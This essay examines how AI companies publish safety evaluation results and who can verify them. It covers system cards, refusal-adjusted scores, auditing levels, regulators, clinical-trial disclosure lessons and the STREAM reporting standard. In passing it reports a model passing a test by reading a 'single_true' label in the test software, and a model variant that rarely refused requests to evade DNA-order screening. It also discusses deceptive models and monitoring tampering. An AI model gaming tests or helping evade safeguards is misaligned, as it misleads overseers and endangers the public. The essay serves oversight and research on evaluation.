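# Publishing AI companies' safety test results, and whether outside researchers can check them

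## What AI companies test and what they publish

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. They publish some of their methods and results, usually when they release a model. Outsiders depend heavily on these publications to judge how dangerous a model is. People disagree about how much companies should have to publish and how far outsiders can check what is published.

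An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations take one of four forms. A question set is a fixed list of questions with an agreed way of grading the answers. In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a computer on which it can write and run programs, and has to reach the goal over many steps. In red-teaming, or jailbreaking, people or other AI models try to break the model's safeguards and get help that it should refuse. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only the usual tools, such as internet search. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), explains that researchers often assign the participants at random.

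### One test from design to published number

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a virology test of whether the model could help a person whose laboratory work keeps going wrong. OpenAI wanted to know this because hands-on troubleshooting is one of the skills an untrained would-be attacker would have to learn.

The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were working toward them wrote and reviewed 322 of them. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and none of the false ones. A model that guessed on each statement at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement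 question right one time in 1,024.

The evaluation protocol is the full description of how the testers ran the test, covering the questions, model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading. It includes elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. If they make little effort, a capable model can look harmless.

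Elicitation is harder when a model has safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of the requests that a biology test contains, and a refusal gets the same score as a question the model could not answer. Testers can switch the filters off, use a "helpful-only" version that the company has not trained to refuse, or correct the score afterwards.

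OpenAI corrected the virology test score for refusals. GPT-6 Astra got 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 63.11% with refusals counted as right ones, which OpenAI treats as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio ran the same test on a pre-release version of the model, left out the refused questions and got 57.8%. OpenAI's two figures imply that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions, and leaving those out would raise 55.78% to roughly 60.2%. A reader could take any of these four scores as the model's result. None of them is wrong, but comparing them with another model's score requires knowing how the testers counted refusals.

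A score also needs a baseline, which is the score of people or of another model on the same test. The 36 virology experts who took this test averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile among them was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that figure to 31%, treated it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the "indicative threshold" for the test. GPT-6 Astra scored well above this threshold.

A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a company's own rules call for stronger precautions. OpenAI defines its thresholds in words. In biology, its High level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert pursuing a new one. A figure like 31% is a proxy for the High level, and OpenAI used four such proxies to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached it. The model passed three. It passed one of those, a 60-question test of practical know-how, only because OpenAI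 counted refusals as right answers, which raised its score from 63.33% to 90% against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI also suspects that two of its tests are saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. It made a judgment to treat the model as High anyway, as a precaution, and added that trials with people in laboratories might change that decision.

### The documents a reader meets

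AI companies publish three main kinds of document about safety. A safety framework contains a company's rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a model's tests and safeguards and is usually published when the model is released. A risk report, published periodically, gives the company's argument for how large the risks from its models are, including models it has not released.

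The framework sets the questions that the other two address. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and the framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company. The system card presents OpenAI's evidence for that conclusion and describes the safeguards.

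The public has no system card to consult while a company's staff are using a model before its release. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked with GPT-6 Astra, at first under restrictions, before its card was public. A risk report can cover that period because the company writes it on a schedule and includes models that only its own staff use.

Even a long system card contains only part of a company's internal material. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its September card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which also contains details that might help attackers. OpenAI's leadership used the internal report when deciding that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

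OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a recent example of how a system card is laid out. OpenAI published it on November 17 for two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The section numbers below follow *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), part of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's series of commentaries on new system cards.

| Part of the card | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety overview | The main findings, the training data, and how OpenAI uses the models internally |
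| 2.1 Capabilities | Tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement (doing the work of AI research) |
| 2.2 Safeguards | Who might misuse the models and how; refusal training; resistance to jailbreaks; live monitoring; protection against rivals who train their own models on the outputs; security |
| 3. Model safety and behaviour | Conduct in ordinary use |
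| 4. Alignment and monitorability | Whether the models deceive or misbehave when nobody has asked them to, and whether overseers can tell from their written-out reasoning; includes findings by the UK's AI Security Institute |

In part 2.1, OpenAI separates the tests it uses to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical from "additional informational assessments". A reader in a hurry can start with the deciding tests. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a shorter update card from October, give an idea of what counts as ordinary use in part 3, such as answers to teenagers, health questions and invented facts.

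OpenAI chooses the order of the parts in its system cards, and that order changes. The September card opened with everyday safety and didn't reach the risk categories in OpenAI's framework until page 71. In the November card, the biology tests began on page 7, judging by the page numbers in Turner's (2026) blog post, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement, a level none of its previously released models had reached. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that the added precautions would be enough if it mattered most.

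Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added six entries to the change log of its September card within four weeks, so anyone who quotes a figure from a card should note the version's date. One model family can have several cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists full cards, addenda and updates, and a reader may need more than one of them to learn what the company tested on a particular model.

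### Where the practice came from

Model cards were first designed for machine-learning systems far narrower than today's. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in October 2018 and published in 2019. They wanted developers to report how well a model works for different groups of people alongside the usual accuracy figures, so that buyers, regulators and other developers could compare models on fairness too. Their template had nine sections, including metrics, testing and training data, and ethical considerations. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) says they filled it in for two example models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxicity.

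Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and adopted their own safety frameworks. McCaslin and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities a key component of both. The companies published the results in the existing model card format, sometimes under a new name. Laws have since added requirements to publish.

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to help people choose a suitable model. Companies now also use it to argue that releasing a model is acceptable. That is a much more demanding use for the same kind of document, and the company making the argument has a stake in the conclusion.

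### Three questions about a published result

Someone who wants to rely on a published result has to ask whether the company ran the test as described, whether someone who repeated the test would get the same result, and whether the result supports the company's safety conclusion. Each question needs different evidence, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another, though people often use the word "verified" for all three.

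Companies sometimes make ordinary mistakes in their tests. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test. In another test, OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying that exactly one did. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". In a third test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours of unaided work, but OpenAI's experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They had the model attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. OpenAI found and disclosed all three problems itself, and a reader who saw only the scores would have had little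 chance of spotting any of them.

Checking whether a result repeats requires a second run, ideally by someone else. The virology test has given consistent results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newer model's score as about 61% on both the original questions and a revised set that leaves less room for shortcuts, so the high scores do not seem to come from tricks in the wording.

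Refusals were much less stable. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. With OpenAI's biology filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, and that one refused every request. Both figures are correct. They describe two variants of a model with one name, and this is why a protocol has to include the exact version. (With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused throughout.)

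Whether a result supports the conclusion is the hardest of the three to settle, and good reporting alone cannot settle it. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the reasoning about risk. For example, in a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model designed DNA sequences, and another program, BPNet, predicted how strongly certain proteins would bind to them. An outsider could repeat that test and get the same score. But the score measures agreement with BPNet's predictions, and OpenAI came to worry that a strong model might score well by copying BPNet's mistakes.

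Reassuring results raise a similar doubt. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra does not need Critical-level treatment in biology because the model fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. In one test, the model had to work out how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Its best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting a threshold for this task is difficult. The wide margin supports OpenAI's conclusion, but the conclusion still assumes that 0.60 is roughly the right threshold and that skill with a harmless protein indicates something about skill with a dangerous one. Repeating the test would not check either assumption.

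The GPT-6.2 card includes a test in which an outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. In a passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for what would be concerning. Until it has one, no score on that test can count for or against the model's safety.

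## Who should see the results: the public, a regulator or an auditor

Much of the argument about openness in AI concerns material that outsiders do not have, such as OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. A company could publish more of this material, show it to a regulator (a government body with legal power over the company), or open its files to an auditor, an outside organisation that examines them in confidence and then publishes a conclusion.

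### The case for the public

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for openness about the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or reviews their claims. She wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

By September 2026 many people wanted evaluators to verify what companies say about safety, including any promises to slow down. Cotra thinks this is premature because the companies' claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company has made public claims that together cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but an auditor who confirmed those scores would establish very little, because training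 may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests.

She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence before anyone worries about verifying claims, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge the evidence themselves instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions.

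One of the three benefits Cotra expects is that rival companies would learn from each other. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward, and past attempts at a private scheme ran into great difficulty. Researchers at AI companies therefore read each other's system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, such as how to monitor a model. They would learn more if these documents were more detailed.

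Openness would also bring scientists from outside the companies into debates about safety standards. They now know too little to contribute much. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less from faster development than company staff do. Cotra expects standards written with their help to trade off safety and speed very differently.

Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spent a month inside a company and released only an overall verdict, nobody could tell whether it had done a good job. Outsiders could see which evaluators are competent if the methods and evidence were published, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. I think this is the hardest point for supporters of confidential review to answer, because readers can judge a verdict based on secret evidence only by the reviewer's reputation.

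METR does not fully meet this standard itself. Cotra notes that METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

### The case for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication can never be enough for the most capable systems, though they agree that companies could publish more. Many of the important details should stay confidential, they argue, and take an expert to interpret. They expect the share of confidential information to grow. For example, companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, or publish less about safeguards so that criminals cannot learn how to break them.

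Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. They want auditors to examine all of it, including its security, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A company runs many versions of its models at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so its best-known product may be well controlled while something riskier runs elsewhere. A thief who copied a model could also run it without any of the safeguards that the system card describes.

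Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An AI auditor could work under similar terms. For instance, the audit could take place on the company's premises, and only part of the audit team could see the most sensitive material. The company's board and executives would get the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary or a version of the report with some material removed.

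An audit report is worth less the more the auditors had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit relied on it.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
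| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of test logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
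| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections; tamper-evident records; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that they examined the same model the company's customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

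In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. The audits achievable soonest, at levels 1 and 2, therefore rely on the company not actively deceiving its auditors. They can still catch many problems caused by carelessness and wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud.

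Auditors can also fail. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that outside auditors missed the continuing fraud at Enron, an energy company that collapsed. The auditors weren't independent of Enron's management, had incentives not to criticise it, and followed formulaic standards. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards such as disclosing financial ties and, from level 3 up, having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR, so they have a stake in the proposal.

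Auditing also needs a standard to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor can check today whether a company followed its own release procedure, but there is no agreed way to check whether a model would resist human control. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers may be better understood as scientists than as auditors, which is close to Cotra's view.

### The case for a regulator

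Unlike the public or an auditor, a regulator can compel a company to hand over evidence, even if it is secret, and can act on what it finds. To get a drug approved in the US, for example, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes that independent laboratories at universities and nonprofits test AI models and publish their procedures and results. It was written in May, after news that the US government was considering a review of models before release, possibly by intelligence officials. The review would not necessarily have stopped a release, and industry executives would have helped design it. The existing government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models under voluntary agreements and concentrated on national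 security.

Most of these criticisms would not apply to a regulator with legal powers and its own experts. Even voluntary government testing has done some good. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release.

A regulator can see all the results while the public stays misinformed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the journal articles that doctors read. The company behind one drug, vilazodone, had run seven relevant trials, of which the FDA judged two positive and five negative. Journals published only the two positive trials, so a doctor who searched the literature would not have found the five negative ones.

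Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials of older antidepressants with 30 trials of four newer ones. Laws and journal rules on registering trials and reporting their results came in around 2005 to 2007, after the FDA had approved all the older drugs. The share of negative trials with a published account that matched the FDA's was 11% for the older drugs and 47% for the newer ones, though the newer drugs had only 15 negative trials, a small sample. Published results still overstated the newer drugs' average advantage over placebo by about a fifth, which was half as much in absolute terms as for the older drugs. The comparison was possible only because the FDA makes its reviews public.

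### Objections to publishing

The obvious reasons to withhold some test information are that it contains hazardous details or trade secrets. Other objections to publication are about how companies will behave if they know everyone will read their results.

If a company must publish bad safety results, it has a reason not to run tests that might produce them. Anderljung and colleagues worry that developers may "put blinders on". Experiments on individuals suggest the temptation is real. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises games in which one participant decides how to divide money with another. When the effect on the other person is uncertain, people use the uncertainty as an excuse to act selfishly while still appearing fair. Companies might well behave similarly, though these experiments cannot show that they do.

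But a company can have this motive not to look for worrying results even if it publishes nothing. Under a safety framework, it has already committed to taking costly precautions if it finds one. Reporting in confidence to a regulator would give it much the same motive. The objection is to letting a company choose its own tests, and the natural remedy is to have outsiders choose some of them.

Companies may also run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public documents whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. A level 2 audit or advance registration could catch this. With advance registration, the company announces a test before running it, along with the measure it will use to judge the result. Readers would then notice if the result never appeared.

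Another complaint is that lawyers end up writing the published reports. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from a METR report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question had to be obviously connected to the risk that a model would act against its developers' wishes. This ruled out open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could then redact what they liked, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. When more people saw it, they raised many new considerations.

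I don't think this example favours confidentiality. The lawyers had edited the answers before METR saw them, and secrecy then kept out people who could have improved the analysis. Taking the final edit away from the company would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options for reviews inside companies. At one end, the public would not learn that a review had taken place. This might make companies more willing to host one, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had fixed anything. A standard rating would reveal a little more and make companies easier to compare.

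Under the most open option, the evaluators would publish a report and keep editorial control, and the company would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed similar limits on redaction. A company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot, so someone outside the company would need to check how it used that exception.

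Publication might also help competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can choose to warn defenders. The warning leads defenders to prepare, but it also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory has made progress. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next investment in research. When evidence of danger is a good enough sign of a competitive threat, some warnings lead the rival to invest sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories the most, so they stay silent more often. Subsidising warnings produces more of them, but makes each one more likely to set off a race. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce that likelihood.

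These results come from a mathematical model, and how often real warnings speed up rivals is an open question. They still expose a tension in Cotra's argument. She wants competitors to read each other's reports and hopes they will pick up methods for making models safer, but they may also learn which capabilities are within reach. This matters less once a model is on sale, because rivals can try it themselves. Ding's argument for a confidential channel is therefore strongest for unreleased models.

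In an essay about ideal transparency, Cotra favours letting everyone see almost anything an AI company's researchers can see. She concedes that this would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and erase much of the US lead over China, and she expects that the world will have to settle for less transparency.

### What compulsory disclosure did in medicine

US researchers enter clinical trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and state in advance the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared results from before and after this became standard, using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit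 on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin think registration is the most likely explanation. Researchers who measure many things and choose which result to emphasize afterwards can usually find something that looks good. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to emphasize it, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%), depending on how many of the two trials that really succeeded were among those 12. That would have been close to the old rate of 57%.

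Kaplan and Irvin also checked some rival explanations. About as many of the later trials used a placebo as before, so they did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies also continued their support, contributing money or medicines to 23 of the 25. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out everything else that changed around 2000, including a possible shortage of effective new drugs. And *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such effect in cancer research, where registered trials were as likely to favour the new drug as unregistered ones. That may be because companies were quicker to register the trials they expected to go well.

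Clinical trial sponsors often fail to report results, even when the law requires it. A US law from 2007 requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due under the law's final rules by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time, and for 63.8% on time or late. Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time.

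The problem has persisted. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law have no results in the registry. In March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency has sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, issued eight formal notices and imposed no fines.

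Even a law without fines seems to get more results posted. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found posted results for 46% of 1,091 trials, and compares this with 77% in earlier research on trials under a legal or funder's mandate. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to the mandates' effect.

Summary results can still mislead, as a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) shows. In Study 329, 275 depressed adolescents took paroxetine, a placebo or an older drug for eight weeks. The company that is now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) paid for the trial, and a 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for depressed adolescents. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the company's data in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) and reached the opposite conclusion. Scores on a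 depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paroxetine also increased serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

After approving the reanalysts' plan, GSK let them use its data through a remote system and see the original case forms for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that these forms let them reclassify some events, for example from "mood lability" to suicidality, which no reader of the published article could have done. Two of the reanalysts had done expert work in lawsuits over GSK's drug, so others have reason to check their judgments too. The reanalysts posted detailed data tables and their code so that others could do this.

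Openness let outsiders find the error, but it did not require anyone to correct it, and correction came very slowly. GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents. But the journal attached its first warning to the article only in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then the article had 451 citations. A judge later dismissed the suit, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports.

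### Where the comparison with AI fails

Medical deadlines would be far too slow for AI. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months, so a report published a year later would describe a model few people still used. A company can also change a model's behaviour from week to week, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

Poor compliance with reporting rules in medicine may not carry over to AI. Thousands of organisations run clinical trials, and many run only a few. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting results were about 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and people would soon notice if one of them failed to publish.

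Registration would probably achieve less in AI than in medicine. It works there because researchers can name a meaningful outcome in advance, such as deaths or heart attacks. Tests of dangerous abilities have few such outcomes. A company could register a poor test, run it as planned and report the score honestly, and the score would still be uninformative.

AI companies also have different incentives from drug companies. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, so a badly run trial that misses a real benefit hurts the company. A company testing its AI for dangerous abilities would often rather find none, and the easiest way to find none is to put little effort into eliciting them. Registering the test would not reveal this, so someone would have to check how hard the testers tried, either from a detailed published protocol or from inside the company.

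Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list of trials, both published and unpublished. Without a similar list of the tests an AI company has run, outsiders cannot tell how many results are missing. A regulator or an auditor could keep such a list and publish it, even if some results had to stay secret.

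## What a published test report must contain

Outsiders need a detailed account of a test to know how hard a company looked for a dangerous ability. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025, sets out what that account should include for question-set tests in chemistry and biology.

### How STREAM works

One of the standard's eight authors, Luca Righetti, had already written a checklist for examining companies' tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, drawing on shortcomings they had noticed in recent reports, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after hearing from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports,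 and the authors clarified wording that had caused trouble.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so normally only 19 to 23 apply to a single test. A report earns one point for a criterion if it contains all or nearly all of the listed information, half a point if it contains only the required minimum, and no points otherwise. The half points recognise good-faith effort. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can scrutinise a test properly only if the report earns full marks on every criterion that applies.

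All the information has to be in one document. If a test's designers published experts' scores in their own paper but the company leaves them out of its system card, the company gets no credit for them. This is strict, but otherwise readers have to piece the evidence together and may miss something. A company can leave out hazardous details without losing marks if an independent party has seen them and provides an attestation.

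A high score means only that the company described its tests fully, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They called this edition version 1 because they expected to revise it. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to the system cards of three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. Each card had details the others lacked, and together the three met 16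 of 23 criteria at least partly, so the companies could have improved their cards a lot by copying each other. All three cards came out before STREAM, and several generations of models have followed, so these scores are a poor guide to current cards.

### Relevance to a threat

For each test, the company must state which danger it relates to by saying who the attacker is, what they would try to do, and which ability of the model would help them. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. Without this explanation, a reader could easily mistake a test of textbook knowledge for a test of practical help.

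The company must also state what score, if any, would be strong evidence that the model has the dangerous ability or lacks it. Some tests can provide strong evidence of only one of these. For example, a model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, but a model that passes may lack it too. For full marks, the company must also say whether it chose the cut-off before running the test, because a company that chooses afterwards can set it just above the model's score.

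Finally, the report needs an example question with an answer, and should note whether it is typical of the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended this in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* in March 2025, with dangerous details such as the name of the virus blacked out, but none of the three cards from that year included an example. The Claude Opus 4 card described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or reasoning and planning. A single example would have made this much clearer.

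### Test construction and grading

The report must state how many questions the test had, what form the answers took, and where the answer key came from. If the company used only part of a longer test, the report must explain how that part was chosen, because unusually hard questions can make a capable model look weak.

The answer format can matter as much as the questions. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question had one right choice. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so it appeared to have made no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which a model has to pick every true statement, and o3 got 44% while o1 got 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had named the format in its card, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so readers had little chance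 of noticing the problem. STREAM now requires companies to point out any departure from the test designers' method.

If people grade open-ended answers, the report must describe their qualifications and instructions, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If an AI model grades them, the report must name that model, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Leaving out these details can hide errors that raise or lower the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders favoured answers from their own model family, which would inflate the score. A grader that rejects a correct answer because of its units would lower the score. Mistakes in the answer key also lower scores, and may keep even a perfect model well below 100%.

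### Elicitation

In this group, the company must identify the exact versions of the model it tested and explain how they differ from the one it released. It must list the safeguards that were switched on and describe any attempt to get around them. It must also explain how it prompted the model, how many attempts it allowed, what tools the model had, and whether the model got extra training for the test. To get full marks, it must also state the limits on time and length.

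If these details are missing, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. A phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" is little help without the data and methods the testers used. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as teaching a model to use tools, made it score about as well as much larger models. Attackers with moderate skills could use many of these techniques.

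Testing a model with its safeguards switched off can understate its abilities, even though it usually seems the more cautious approach. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI system card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests, perhaps because the training that removed the other version's refusals also damaged its abilities. They therefore recommend testing both versions.

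### Performance

An average can hide rare but alarming results. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over its runs but scores 68.8% in its best one. For a dangerous ability, the best run may matter more, since one good set of instructions could be enough to cause harm. The company has to choose suitable summary figures, normally the average, the maximum or both. To get full marks, it must also explain its choice.

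A test report must also give a margin of uncertainty and the number of runs. Without these, readers may mistake a lucky score for a real improvement, or a small gap between a model and human experts for a real one.

The last requirement in this group is that the company report results under different test conditions, such as with and without tools, or say that it didn't vary the conditions. This makes it harder for a company to run a test several ways and publish only the most reassuring score.

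### Baselines

If the company compares the model with people, it must state how many took the test, how it recruited them, how they scored, and what their qualifications were, since "expert" can mean almost anyone with a relevant degree. It must also describe the time and resources they had and, for full marks, how it motivated them. People who are rushed or badly paid will do worse than they could, which will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

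Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts for six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took the test in a harder format than the model did. STREAM requires companies to disclose such differences between the human and AI tests.

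A company that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. Comparing against older models can hide danger, because each new model may look like only a small step beyond the last even as the series becomes dangerous. The company could instead ask a panel of independent experts, before the test, what score would worry them.

### Interpretation

The company must connect its conclusion to the evidence and explain which tests counted most. It must also state what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered those criteria in advance with a credible outsider. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the company would move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five listed results occurred. Without such a rule, a company can explain away each bad result as it arrives, and readers can't tell whether any result would have led to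 a different conclusion.

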